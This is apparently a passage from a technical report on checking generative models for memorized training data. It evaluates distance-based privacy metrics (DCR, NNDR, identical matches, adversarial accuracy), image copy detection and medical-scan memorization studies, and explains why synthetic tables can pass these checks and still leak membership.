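Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, searched training data with image-retrieval methods of this kind. They found that Stable Diffusion can assemble an image from foreground and background objects it has memorized. It may also reproduce an object recognizably without matching its pixels, which they call reconstructive memory. Nasr and colleagues' threshold would exclude many of these cases, which is partly why the two 2023 studies give different impressions of how much the same model copies.

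A good embedding still needs a suitable cut-off. Di and colleagues labelled 1,500 generated images by hand as full copies, partial copies or new images, and compared SSCD's scores with the labels. With the 0.5 cut-off used in earlier papers, SSCD sorted only 66% of the partial copies and new images correctly. A different cut-off would have caught 99% of the partial copies while wrongly flagging 1% of the new images. These tests compared each output with only 498 known images, and a full training set offers many more chances of a false match.

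SSCD can miss many copies in benchmarks of edited photographs. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) reports that SSCD found 63% of the copies when 90% of its alarms had to be correct, or 38% without an adjustment called score normalization. A newer network that compares images pair by pair found 75%.

Ross and colleagues found that two reasonable distances can disagree widely. They drew 50,000 images each from a diffusion model and a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, and ranked the outputs by SSCD distance and by calibrated pixel distance. On each list, they labelled the 300 closest pairs for the diffusion model and the 250 closest for the GAN as exact copies, reconstructive copies or neither, stopping there because images farther down no longer looked memorized. Together the two lists contained just under 600 different images for the diffusion model and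 just under 500 for the GAN, so they hardly overlapped. Many of the closest pairs were not copies, and each list included copies missing from the other. For the GAN, the SSCD list included some reconstructive copies, while the calibrated pixel list included none.

### Copies of medical scans

A detector trained on photographs may not suit medical scans, which look much alike to a non-specialist. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained a separate detector for each kind of scan. Each detector learns to place a scan close to flipped, rotated and contrast-adjusted versions of itself and far from other scans. The detectors compress each three-dimensional scan to 32 numbers and each X-ray to 128, and measure the similarity of two scans as the correlation between their numbers.

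To set the threshold, they found the most similar validation scan for every training scan and took the 95th percentile of those similarities. They then generated as many scans as the training set contained. A training scan counted as memorized if its closest synthetic scan was above the threshold. The diffusion model they ran on all four datasets, built with the medical imaging software MONAI, gave these results:

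| Scans | Number in training | Training scans memorized | Synthetic scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart artery CT (small volumes around plaques) | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

Averaged over these four models and three others, 37.2% of the training scans were memorized and 68.7% of the synthetic scans were copies. The published version, *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2025), gives the same averages. The percentages refer to scans rather than people, and the 242 heart volumes came from only 51 patients.

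Some of these matches would occur without copying. The threshold was set so that 5% of training scans have a validation scan above it. The heart and knee datasets had about four times as many synthetic scans as validation scans, so up to 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of the training scans could have been flagged by chance. The reported shares are more than twice that. Dar and colleagues also ran the detector on X-rays that the model had not trained on. It wrongly flagged 5.9% of these X-rays when the model generated 10,000 images and 9.5% when it generated 20,000, so a fixed threshold becomes less reliable as the sample grows.

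They checked the detector against hand labels for 100 pairs per dataset. It caught 81% to 100% of the copies and correctly identified 86% to 95% of the new scans as new. Two experts also graded samples of the flagged scans. Of 25 brain scans, one expert judged 3 to be new, 22 to be copies with small structural differences and none to be exact copies. The other judged 1 to be new, 12 to be copies with small differences and 12 to be exact copies. The experts largely agreed on whether a scan was a copy, but not on how exact it was.

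A GAN trained on the X-rays produced reasonably realistic images and no copies, though the detector falsely flagged a few. Another GAN, trained on the three-dimensional scans, produced unrealistic images, but the detector flagged some of them because they shared a general outline with a real scan. A flagged image that is unrealistic may therefore reveal very little about a patient.

### Copies of part of an image

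Whole-image distances can miss a copy that covers only a small area. If an output reproduces a tumour that fills 2% of the image, and every other pixel differs from the original by 0.3, the root-mean-square pixel distance is 0.297. It would be 0.3 if the tumour's pixels differed by that much too.

Di and colleagues separate the foreground of each image from the background. They compare whole images, foregrounds and backgrounds, in that order, using a similarity measure based on brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. An output is a full copy if the whole image matches, and a foreground or background copy if only that part does. The distinction matters because a copied background pattern is usually harmless, while a copied face or artwork may not be. They chose this measure over SSCD because SSCD could miss near-identical images that differed in a small region. Their measure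 was also faster, comparing one output with 500 training images in 24 seconds instead of more than five minutes.

They also found that one caption can lead to copies of many training images. With 20 outputs per caption, the outputs for some captions matched up to 17 different images. Comparing each output only with the image that belonged to its caption would have missed most of these matches.

Partial copying may matter most for rare features. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* compared synthetic maps of brain anatomy with their closest training maps and judged that the model had not memorized them. But the synthetic tumours resembled training tumours more than the synthetic healthy anatomy resembled training anatomy. The paper suggests that tumours are more like outliers because their shapes and positions are more distinctive, and acknowledges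 that the criteria for memorization are subjective. A hospital should therefore compare tumours or implants separately from the rest of the scan.

### When a person has to look

No distance described here can replace inspection, but a person can't look at every output. A program can confirm exact matches, so those need no inspection. For the rest, the tester can rank the outputs by two distances that make different mistakes, such as calibrated pixel distance and SSCD for images, or distances scaled by range and by percentile for tables. A person then works down each list until about 60 pairs in a row contain no copy. The tester can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the pairs around that rank are copies. Ross and colleagues used a similar procedure and inspected about 1% of the outputs.

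Some pairs need a person's judgement wherever they fall on the lists, including those that only one of the two distances flags, those whose training record is an outlier, and those that match only in a face, a tumour or a few identifying columns. For scans, the reviewer should be a radiologist.

The reviewer should not know which pairs come from the model. The tester can mix in pairs that each match a held-out record with its closest training record. The share of these pairs that the reviewer calls copies shows how often real, unrelated records look like copies. Because experts disagree, a second person should judge the same pairs, and where privacy is at stake, the tester should treat a pair as a copy if either reviewer does.

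## Computing and reading the distance checks

Once a distance and a held-out set have been chosen, the checks are mostly arithmetic. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), a review, lists exact match counts, the distance to closest record (DCR), the nearest-neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) and nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy among the popular ones. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) examined what twelve vendors of synthetic data publish about their methods and found that seven used DCR, five the identical match share (IMS) and three NNDR. Synthetic tables are usually released only if they pass all the tests, but a table that passes can still leak a record.

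### Eight records in two columns

Suppose a table has two numeric columns, both already scaled to run from 0 to 1. The training records are A (0.20, 0.30), B (0.25, 0.35) and C (0.95, 0.90). A and B lie close together, and C is alone in the opposite corner. H1 and H2 are held-out records, and the model generates G1, G2 and G3. The table gives each record's DCR and its NNDR, which is the DCR divided by the distance to the second-nearest training record:

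| Record | Values | Nearest training record | DCR | Distance to second nearest | NNDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | (0.94, 0.90) | C | 0.010 | 0.882 | 0.01 |
| G2 | (0.23, 0.33) | B | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.67 |
| G3 | (0.85, 0.80) | C | 0.141 | 0.750 | 0.19 |
| H1 | (0.22, 0.33) | A and B, tied | 0.036 | 0.036 | 1.00 |
| H2 | (0.60, 0.60) | B | 0.430 | 0.461 | 0.93 |

G1 is a near-copy of C. It differs from C by 0.01 in one column, and the next-nearest training record is 88 times as far away. G2 is ordinary, because A, B and the held-out H1 are all within 0.05 of it. G3 is harder to classify. It is twice as far from C as A is from B, so few people would call it a copy, yet no other real record is near it.

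### Identical match share

IMS counts the generated records that exactly equal a training record:

IMS = (generated records equal to a training record) / (all generated records)

The table passes if its IMS is no higher than the share of held-out records that equal a training record. In the example both shares are zero, so the table passes despite G1.

*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* reports the same failure on real data. The researchers deliberately overfitted RealTabFormer, a language model that writes table rows, until its loss was twice the best value. On records of Texas hospital patients, IMS was 0.016, but a score based on DCR was 0.478, on a scale where 0 means no more close records than expected and 1 means every generated record is suspiciously close. On the Adult census table, the same overfitting gave an IMS of 0.87. The Texas table had 28 columns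 and Adult had 15, so a copied Texas row probably had more chances to differ from the original.

The result can change a great deal depending on whether testers sort numbers into bins first and whether they count repeated copies once or every time. Testers often bin numbers, as Ganev and De Cristofaro did. With five equal bins per column, all three generated records in the example fall into the same bins as a training record, and IMS rises from 0% to 100%. For the 300 rows that Gemini generated for the Adult table, counting every matching row gives an IMS of 69%, and counting only distinct matches gives 8%.

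The pass rule can also fail a synthetic table from a model that copies nothing. At the rate of chance matches in the Adult table, 1,000 synthetic rows from such a model would include two or more matches, and so fail, about 30% of the time. Allowing up to three matches, as suggested earlier, avoids most of these false alarms.

### Distance to closest record

For a generated record g and training records t,

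DCR(g) = min over t of d(g, t)

The tester calculates the DCR from every generated record and every held-out record to the training set. The table passes if the 5th percentile of the generated DCRs is at least as large as the 5th percentile of the held-out DCRs. Because both groups are measured against the same training records, the test needs no correction for the sizes of the training and held-out sets.

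The example fails this check because the 5th percentile, interpolated between the sorted values, is 0.012 for the generated records and 0.056 for the held-out ones. With so few records, the percentile is close to the minimum.

Taken literally, the rule would also be failed by a perfect model about half the time. If the generated records come from exactly the same distribution as the held-out ones, either group is equally likely to have the smaller 5th-percentile distance. Vendors may rarely notice, because most generators imitate the data imperfectly and their records lie a little too far from the training records.

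A better version uses the 5th percentile of the held-out distances as a cut-off and counts the generated records below it. With 1,000 records in each group, a model that copies nothing puts about 50 below the cut-off. The standard deviation of that count is about 10, including the uncertainty in the cut-off itself. Such a model would set off an alarm at 67 or more about 5% of the time. On average, about 17 near-copies among the 1,000 generated records would be enough to reach 67.

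The most common false alarm comes from a generator that produces mainly typical records, as Nnona's fine-tuned model probably did. The check can also miss real copies when a generator imitates the data badly. If 49 of 1,000 outputs are slightly altered copies and the other 951 are far from every real record, the 5th-percentile distance falls among the 951 and the table passes.

Papers also use the name DCR for other statistics. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* reports a "DCR ratio", which is the average DCR of the generated records divided by the average distance from each real record to its nearest real neighbour. It was between 0.57 and 0.99 for fine-tuned language models and above 1 for models given examples only in the prompt. An average can hide copies. If a tenth of the generated records are exact copies and the rest have a DCR 11% above the average distance between real neighbours, the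 ratio is still 1.0. Outliers also distort the ratio. In the example it is 0.060/0.344 = 0.17, and C alone accounts for 86% of the denominator.

### Near-duplicate rate

The simplest way to turn distances into a count of copies is a fixed threshold τ:

near-duplicate rate = (generated records with DCR below τ) / (all generated records)

With τ = 0.02, only G1 counts as a near-copy. With τ = 0.03, G2 does too, although the held-out H1 is almost as close to the training data.

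A suitable threshold depends on the number of columns. Suppose a table has 10,000 real rows and one normally distributed column with a standard deviation of 1. A typical new row then has about 80 real rows within 0.01 of it, so the threshold in *Categorical Prior Lock-in* flags nearly everything. With six independent columns of this kind, a new row practically never has a neighbour that close, so almost every flagged row is a copy. The tester can see which situation applies by also calculating the share of held-out records that the threshold flags. The difference between the generated and held-out rates is a rough estimate of the share of copies. Comparing the rates also provides a natural pass rule, which a fixed threshold lacks.

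### Nearest-neighbour distance ratio

NNDR measures how much closer a generated record is to one training record than to any other:

NNDR(g) = (distance to nearest training record) / (distance to second nearest)

Vendors use the same pass rule as for DCR, so the 5th percentile of the generated ratios must be at least as large as that of the held-out ratios. Image researchers more often judge each output separately and count it as a copy if its ratio is below one third, as Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues did with celebrity faces.

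The one-third rule correctly flags G1. It passes G2, and it flags G3 only because C is isolated. The nearest other training record to C is 0.89 away, so any generated record within 0.22 of C has a ratio below one third. By contrast, B is within 0.22 of A. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe the relative distance as extra protection for outliers, and flagging G3 is useful in that sense, since G3 might suggest to an outsider that a real person has similar values. But the flag isn't evidence that the model reproduced C.

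The rule also produces false alarms in crowded regions if the data have few columns. If real records are spread evenly around a generated one and vary in d independent ways, the nearest is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius s, where s is the distance to the second-nearest. A ball of radius r·s fills a fraction r^d of that ball, so an ordinary generated record has an NNDR below r with probability r^d. For r = 1/3, this is 11% with two columns and 0.4% with five.

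*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* applies the threshold to squared distances and notes that papers on images often set it to one third, a value it calls somewhat arbitrary. A threshold of one third on squared distances equals 0.58 on plain distances, which ordinary records satisfy 33% of the time with two columns and 6% with five. Two papers that both use "one third" can therefore count very different numbers of copies if only one of them squares the distances.

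With many columns, the one-third threshold becomes too strict. The earlier intensive-care record that reproduced half of a patient's values has a ratio of 0.76, so the threshold would miss it. Comparing its ratio with those of held-out records would detect it, because theirs would all be close to 1.

Neither version works when the training data contains duplicates. If C appears twice, the two nearest training records to G1 are the two copies of C, so its NNDR is 1. *Reducing Memorisation* therefore calls the criterion meaningless for duplicated records, which CIFAR-10 contains. The tester should merge repeated records before calculating the ratio.

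### The share closer to the training set

Hudovernik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RELDIFF*, write the share of generated records that lie closer to the training set as a formula:

share = average over g of I(g), where I(g) = 1 if g is closer to the training set, 0 if it is closer to the held-out set, and ½ if the distances are equal

If a model has learned the general pattern but nothing about particular records, every real record is equally likely to be the one nearest to a generated record, because all the real records come from the same source and a random split decided which ones went into training. The expected share of generated records whose nearest real record is a training record is then the training set's share of all the real records, which is 0.5 for sets of equal size and 0.8 for an 80/20 split. For N generated records and an expected share p, the standard error is √(p(1 −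 p)/N). With 1,000 generated records, it is 1.6 percentage points when p is 0.5 and 1.3 points when p is 0.8. A model that copies nothing should therefore score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of tests with equal sets and 1,000 generated records.

In the example, G1 and G3 are closer to the training set, while G2 is only 0.010 from H1 and so closer to the held-out set. The share closer to the training set is 2/3 against an expected 3/5, but the standard error is 28 points, so the difference is uninformative.

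The 1.6-point figure is a minimum, because the formula treats the real records as fixed. Some real records are nearest to more of the output than others, so the share also depends on which records the random split puts in each set. For a single numeric column with 500 real records on each side, this adds a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, which generating more records would not reduce. The tester can estimate this effect by pooling the two real sets, splitting them at random many times and measuring how much the share varies.

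A generator of typical records does not raise a false alarm here, since typical records are close to both the training and held-out sets. But this check is less sensitive than the count below the held-out 5th percentile. A near-copy always counts as closer to the training set, whereas an ordinary record does so half the time, so each near-copy adds only half a record to the expected count. It therefore takes about 52 near-copies in 1,000 records to reach the alarm level of 2.6 points above 50%, compared with about 17 for the count below the 5th percentile. If that count is high but the share closer to the training set is normal, the generator probably favours typical records, and if both are high, it is probably copying.

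*Creation begins with understanding* corrects for an uneven split by subtracting the expected share and replacing negative results with zero. This makes averages harder to read because negative chance results no longer cancel positive ones. With 1,000 records and equal sets, the corrected score for a model that copies nothing averages about 0.6 points. The paper's formula also counts a tie as closer to the held-out set, and ties are frequent in tables made mostly of categories. If 10% of the generated rows tie and nothing is copied, the share counted as closer to the training set falls to 45%, which could hide a good deal of copying.

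### Nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy

The previous check looks only outward from the generated records. Yale, Dash and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Preserving Synthetic Health Data*, introduced one that works in both directions. It measures how well a simple rule could separate a real set T from a generated set S of the same size n, by checking whether each record's nearest neighbour is in its own set or the other one:

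AA(T, S) = ½ × [share of T closer to another record in T than to any in S + share of S closer to another record in S than to any in T]

If the two sets are indistinguishable, AA is about 0.5. If the generated records are unrealistic, each set keeps to itself and AA approaches 1. If every generated record copies a different real one, each record's nearest neighbour is its twin in the other set, and AA is 0. The tester calculates AA once with the held-out set and once with the training set, and the difference is the privacy loss:

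privacy loss = AA(held-out, generated) − AA(training, generated)

Yale and colleagues tested this on MIMIC-III, a database of about 40,000 intensive-care patients:

| Method | AA with training set | AA with held-out set | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the original data | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Obfuscating only a few identifying columns | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Multivariate bell curve | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
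| GAN | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

The second row shows why it helps to compare whole records. The method was labeled "differential privacy", but it protected only the columns that might identify a patient and left the rest of each record exposed. The third row's loss is low because the model was too simple to fit the data. A low loss means little unless both AA scores are near 0.5.

Theodorou, Xiao and Sun (2023), in *Synthesize Extremely High-dimensional Longitudinal Electronic Health Records via Hierarchical Autoregressive Language Model*, accept a loss of up to 0.03. If a fraction c of the generated records copy different training records and the rest are ordinary, both halves of AA(training, generated) fall from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − c), and the loss is c/2. A limit of 0.03 therefore allows about 6% of the generated records to be copies.

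This holds only if the calculation uses the whole training set. Theodorou and colleagues drew 5,000 records from each set, and they drew 100,000 training records for another test, so the 5,000 were at most a twentieth of the training data. The original of a copied record would therefore be in the sample at most 5% of the time, and even a generator that only copied training records would pass, with an expected loss of no more than 0.025. Their model also did well on other privacy tests, but this one could not have detected such copying.

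AA has a small downward bias. Each record has n − 1 possible neighbours in its own set and n in the other, so for identical distributions the expected value is (n − 1)/(2n − 1), slightly below 0.5. This is 0.495 with 50 records per set and 0.4 with three. Pedersen (2021) published code that corrects for the bias. It hardly matters for the loss, because it affects both scores equally.

### Comparing distances region by region

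All of these checks give one verdict for the whole table, and a model may copy in one region while imitating another badly. Meehan and colleagues designed a test for this situation. It uses three samples (training, held-out and generated) and needs no access to the model's density, so it works for GANs. The steps are:

1. Calculate the DCR of every held-out and every generated record.
2. Divide the data into cells by running k-means, a clustering algorithm, on the training records, and assign each record to a cell.
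3. Within each cell, sort the m generated and n held-out DCRs together from smallest to largest, and add up the ranks of the generated ones to get R.
4. Calculate U = R − m(m + 1)/2. This is the number of pairs, out of m × n, in which the generated record is farther from the training data than the held-out one.
5. Convert U to a standard score, Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).
6. Average the Z scores over the cells, weighting each by its share of the held-out records and skipping cells that contain too few generated ones.

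A negative score means that generated records tend to be closer to the training data than new real records are, which indicates copying. A positive score indicates underfitting. If the model matches the true distribution, the score in each cell averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, so a value below −5 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

The eight records, treated as one cell, illustrate the arithmetic. The DCRs in order are 0.010 (G1), 0.028 (G2), 0.036 (H1), 0.141 (G3) and 0.430 (H2). The generated records have ranks 1, 2 and 4, so R = 7 and U = 7 − 6 = 1. The generated record is farther away in only one of the six pairs, G3 and H1. The expected U is 3 and its standard deviation is √3, so Z = −1.2. The negative Z suggests copying, but the normal approximation needs more than 20 records in each group.

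With 100 generated and 100 held-out records in a cell, the expected U is 5,000 and its standard deviation is about 409. If 30 of the generated records are near-copies and the other 70 are ordinary, U falls to about 3,500 and Z is −3.7. Z reaches −5 at about 41 near-copies. Because the test uses ranks, a few huge distances cannot dominate the result as they can an average.

Meehan and colleagues use a VAE trained on handwritten digits to show why cells are needed. One cell scored −8.54 and another scored +3.30. The final average can still hide such differences, so the tester should also read each cell's score. With 20 cells, flagging any cell that scores below −3 gives at least one false alarm about 3% of the time.

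The distance measure causes most of the other false alarms, since a poor measure may place typical outputs close to training records for reasons unrelated to copying. A region where the model produces only the most typical records also gets a negative score. The test is weak for the outliers this report covers, because a cell around one isolated record would contain almost no held-out records for comparison. K-means either merges the outlier with its distant neighbours or leaves it in a cell that the test has to skip.

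### A formal rate of copying

Testing within cells reduces cancellation but doesn't remove it, because copying and underfitting can occur in the same cell. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, built a model of two crescent-shaped clusters that outputs a random training record 40% of the time and a badly fitted point the rest of the time. The three-sample test detected no copying because the badly fitted points outnumbered the copies. If 40 of every 100 outputs are copies closer to the training data than any held-out record, and the other 60 are farther than all of them, the output is farther in 60% of the pairs of outputs and held-out records. With 100 held-out records, Z is +2.4, which a tester would read as underfitting.

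Their alternative defines copying separately for each training record. Let p(B) be the probability that a new real record lands in a region B, and q(B) the probability that a generated one does. A generated record x′ is a (λ, γ)-copy of a training record x if there is a ball B centred on x such that

- x′ lies in B,
- q(B) ≥ λ·p(B), so the model produces that region at least λ times too often, and
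- p(B) ≤ γ, so the region covers only a small part of the real data.

The tester chooses λ (more than 1) and γ (between 0 and 1). The copy rate is the share of generated records that are copies of some training record. It is 1 for a model that only replays its training data and 0 for a perfect model. For the crescents, it is 40%, which is the correct value.

Compared with the other checks, this definition gives a quantity that is easier to interpret, and badly fitted outputs elsewhere cannot offset it. It also accounts for how common real records are nearby, without using a fixed distance. For example, G2 would not count as a copy of B if real records landed near B as often as generated ones do.

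Estimating p(B) is the difficult part, because the ball around a copied record is usually so small that it contains no other real record. Bhattacharjee and colleagues assume that the data are smooth at small scales, so that the probability of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power k, where k is usually the number of independent ways the records vary. They can then count the training records in a larger ball and scale down. Suppose k is 2, and a ball of radius 0.2 around a training record contains 40 of the 10,000 training records, or 0.4%. A ball of radius 0.02 should contain a hundredth of that share, or 0.004%. If 50 of 100,000 generated records fall in the small ball, q is 0.05%, and the model generates records there 12.5 times as often as it should. This exceeds a threshold of λ = 10, so all 50 count as copies.

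The procedure finds the largest such ball around each training record, then draws new outputs and counts how many land in any of the balls. It needs no held-out records, which helps when data are scarce. The paper proves that the estimate is accurate if the smoothness assumption holds and the training set is large enough. It also proves that without an assumption of this kind, the amount of data required can be arbitrarily large.

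The result is sensitive to k. In the same example, using k = 3 would suggest that the model overproduces the region by a factor of 125. The estimate is least reliable for rare records, because the larger ball around an isolated record such as C must extend to a different cluster, where the scaling rule probably fails. Tables with categories or rounded numbers also break the assumption, because many records share the same position.

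The definition has two other limits. It can flag a model that copies no one but makes too many varied records in one small region. If 1% of real records lie in a region that supplies 20% of the output, every output there counts as a copy at λ = 10 and γ = 1%. The definition can also miss copying. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that it would not detect a generator that puts a colour filter over its training images, since the results are far from the originals in pixel distance.

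### What each check detects

No single check covers exact copies, altered copies and copying confined to one region, so the choice depends on which of these matters and which false alarms the tester can tolerate:

| Check | What it detects | Usual threshold | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS | Exact copies | No higher than for held-out records | Common rows that match by chance, especially after binning |
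| DCR, 5th percentile | Many outputs unusually close to training records | At least the held-out 5th percentile | A generator of typical records, or pure chance (half the time for a perfect model) |
| Near-duplicate rate | Outputs within a fixed distance of a training record | No standard; 0.01 in standardized columns in one study | Dense data with few columns |
| NNDR | Outputs close to one training record and far from the rest | One third per record, or at least the held-out 5th percentile | Ordinary outputs near an isolated record |
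| Share closer to training | A general pull towards the training set | 50% for equal sets or 80% for an 80/20 split, plus about two standard errors | Expecting 50% when the sets differ in size |
| Adversarial accuracy | Overfitting, measured in both directions | Loss of at most 0.03 | Chance differences between small samples |
| Three-sample test | Copying concentrated in some regions | Strongly negative score, such as below −5 | A region where the model produces only typical records |
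| Copy rate | The share of outputs that copy a particular record | No standard; the tester sets λ and γ | Overproduction of a small region, or a wrong value of k |

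## Why a synthetic dataset can pass the distance checks and still leak a record

Most of the checks above reduce thousands of distances to one number for the whole table. A few copied records hardly change that number, so a table that contains them can still pass. A table can also make it possible to tell that someone was in the training data, even if none of its rows is close to that person's record.

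### Ten copies in 10,000 rows

Suppose a hospital trains a generator on 10,000 patients, holds out another 10,000 and publishes 10,000 generated rows. Ten of these rows are exact copies of outliers in the training set, and the rest are ordinary. On average, half of the 9,990 ordinary rows are closer to the training set than to the holdout set, as are all ten copies. The expected share of rows closer to the training set is therefore (4,995 + 10)/10,000, or 50.05% instead of 50%. The standard error is 0.5 points, ten times the shift, so this check is unlikely to reveal the copies.

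The other summaries barely change either:

| Check | Expected without copies | Expected with ten copies | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share closer to training | 50% | 50.05% | Standard error of 0.5 points |
| Rows below the held-out 5th percentile | 500 | 509.5 | Standard deviation of about 31 rows |
| Loss in adversarial accuracy | 0 | 0.0005 | Usual limit of 0.03 |
| Three-sample test, one cell | 0 | −0.12 | Alarm at about −5 |

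The 5th-percentile distance is now the one that would otherwise have been at the 4.9th percentile. If the records vary in five independent ways, it is about 0.4% smaller, which is less than the roughly 0.9% it varies by chance.

The identical match share would rise from zero to 0.1%, and the table would fail this check if no held-out row matched a training row. But if the model changed one digit in each copy, the share would stay at zero. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) warns that a lack of exact matches does not establish privacy.

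Even with 100 copied patients, the table would pass about three times in four, because the expected share would be 50.5% and the alarm level is 50.8%. Generating more rows improves detection only slowly. If one row in 1,000 is a copy, the expected share doesn't reach the alarm level until the table has about 2.7 million rows.

Du and Li (2025) argue in *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis Algorithms* that distance to closest record (DCR) measures average privacy loss over the data, whereas privacy has to hold for every individual. They also argue that DCR overstates the risk when real records lie in tight clusters. A held-out baseline corrects for the clusters, but the result is still an average.

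Ganev and De Cristofaro built an extreme example using points in a plane, where outliers made up about a tenth of the training records. Their synthetic table contained every outlier, moved by a tiny amount, plus the point (0, 0) repeated five times as often as there were training records. The outliers were only about 2% of the rows, so the 5th percentile came from the (0, 0) rows, and the table passed the tests for IMS, DCR and NNDR. In another example, the synthetic table was an exact copy of the held-out set. It also passed, because its distances were identical to the baseline, although it contained half of the real records.

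### Membership leaks in tables that pass

No ordinary generator would produce those two tables. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary generators leak when their output passes the distance checks. They trained three generators on each of the Adult census table, a sample of the UK census and a Portuguese bank's marketing records. IndHist draws every column independently, BayNet models how the columns depend on one another, and CTGAN is a GAN designed for tables.

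The experiment used 100 unusual training records as targets in each of the nine pairings, with tables generated from models trained with and without each target. A table counted as private only if it passed all three tests (IMS, DCR and NNDR). Every table passed in seven of the nine pairings. The other two pairings both used BayNet, and 12% of the UK census tables and 0.4% of the bank tables failed.

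The researchers then ran a membership inference attack on each target, using a classifier trained to distinguish synthetic tables made with the target's record in the training data from tables made without it. In most pairings, the classifier's AUC was at least 0.6 for a substantial fraction of the targets, and for some it was at least 0.8. On the UK census, the attack was just as successful when the researchers left out the tables that had failed.

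They repeated the test for BayNet on Adult with all 1,000 training records as targets, so that choosing unusual records could not exaggerate the risk. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54 of those. Every table again passed the distance checks. They used about 500 tables of each kind per record, so chance alone would rarely produce an AUC above 0.54. The leak was therefore real for a fifth of the records, though an AUC of 0.6 gives an attacker only a small advantage.

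A different percentile would not have helped, because every BayNet table made from Adult passed the DCR test at all percentiles from 0 to 10. The researchers examined one table from a model trained on a record with an AUC of 0.84. Even the table's closest row was farther from the training data than the closest held-out record was, so the leak in that table probably did not come from a near-copy.

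One study measured how many training records an attack on two diffusion models, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, could identify without mistaking any outside record for a training record. The researchers trained ten models of each type, generated one table from each, and tested 200 training records and 200 outside records per model. All 20 tables passed the DCR test. An attacker who saw only generated data identified more than 5% of the training records for most tables and more than 10% for some. With access to the model itself, the attacker identified more than 20% for most tables.

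The average DCR was no better a guide to risk. Its correlation with the attack's success ranged from −0.03 to 0.47, where a positive value means that tables farther from the training data leaked more. With only ten tables per model, even 0.47 could easily be due to chance.

A smaller study, *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cheng and Bahmani, 2025), also found that TabDDPM can leak, although earlier researchers had judged it safe based on DCR. Its attacks reached an AUC of 0.97 on a table of online shoppers and 0.83 on a table of credit card clients, but they did not work on TabSyn, another diffusion model for tables. The attacks require the model itself, so they would not apply to a hospital that publishes only a table.

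### The only person from Holland

The clearest case that Yao and colleagues describe involves a GAN. Across their nine pairings, the record with the highest AUC, 0.94, was a person in the Adult table whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands", a value that none of the other 48,841 people had. When they trained CTGAN with this record in the training data, 92% of the synthetic tables contained at least one row with that country. When they trained it without the record, none did. Anyone who found the value in a synthetic table could therefore conclude that this person was in the training data. Yet every table passed the DCR test and the combined test.

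This one value probably accounts for nearly all of the leak, because an attacker who only checked whether the country appeared, and guessed when it was missing, would have an AUC of 0.92 + 0.08/2 = 0.96, about the same as the trained attack's.

The value does not have to appear often. If one row in 400 had the country, the chance that a 1,000-row synthetic table contained it would be 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. Such a table would have two or three of these rows on average, compared with one in the training data. Some over-production is expected, because CTGAN's training method is designed to give rare categories extra weight.

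The country probably never appears in the other tables because the generator can only produce countries that are in its training table. Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines point out in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics* that some generators take their list of possible values from the training table.

The distance checks missed the leak because the generated rows with the telltale country did not otherwise resemble the person's record, and other generated rows were closer to it. When a tester adds up the differences over 15 columns, a matching country reduces the distance by 1, whether that country is the Netherlands or the United States.

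These rows are not near-copies. They reveal that the person was in the table, but not the person's age, job or income.

A tester could catch this leak by listing the category values that only one training record has and searching for them in the generated rows. Yao and colleagues accept that this check is possible but note that leaks can also come from combinations of columns. A table with 15 columns has 105 pairs of columns and 455 sets of three, and any of them could contain a combination of values that only one person has. They recommend membership inference because an attack can learn which features expose a person, whereas the designer of a distance check has to assume them in advance.

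### When the scores themselves leak

The checks can even cause a leak. Some vendors show users the distance scores of each synthetic table as evidence that it is safe. Ganev and De Cristofaro (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) showed that users who can get these scores repeatedly can reconstruct training records. They tested five generators on several datasets and recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data, counting digit images with one wrong pixel as recovered. All the synthetic tables had passed the vendors' tests. In a 14-column version of the Adult table with 116 outliers, they recovered 78% to 95% of the outliers, depending on the generator.

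The leak came mainly from the scores, because the vendors' software calculates them from the private records without adding noise. Ganev and De Cristofaro showed this with a generator that draws every column independently and so cannot memorize whole rows. They still recovered about 79% of the training records in a small six-column table.

Training with differential privacy did not help. On the same table, the researchers recovered more than 95% of the outliers from every generator, even under strict privacy settings. The privacy guarantee covers the model but not the scores, which are calculated separately from the same records. Adding noise to the scores would protect the records, but each new score would use up part of a fixed privacy budget, so the vendor could not offer unlimited data.

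The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many scores a user can obtain. With one synthetic table and one set of scores, Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered 8% to 17% of the outliers in the six-column table, and most of their guesses were wrong. They recovered none from the larger tables. A hospital that runs the checks privately and publishes one table with one set of scores is therefore much less exposed than a service that scores any table on request.

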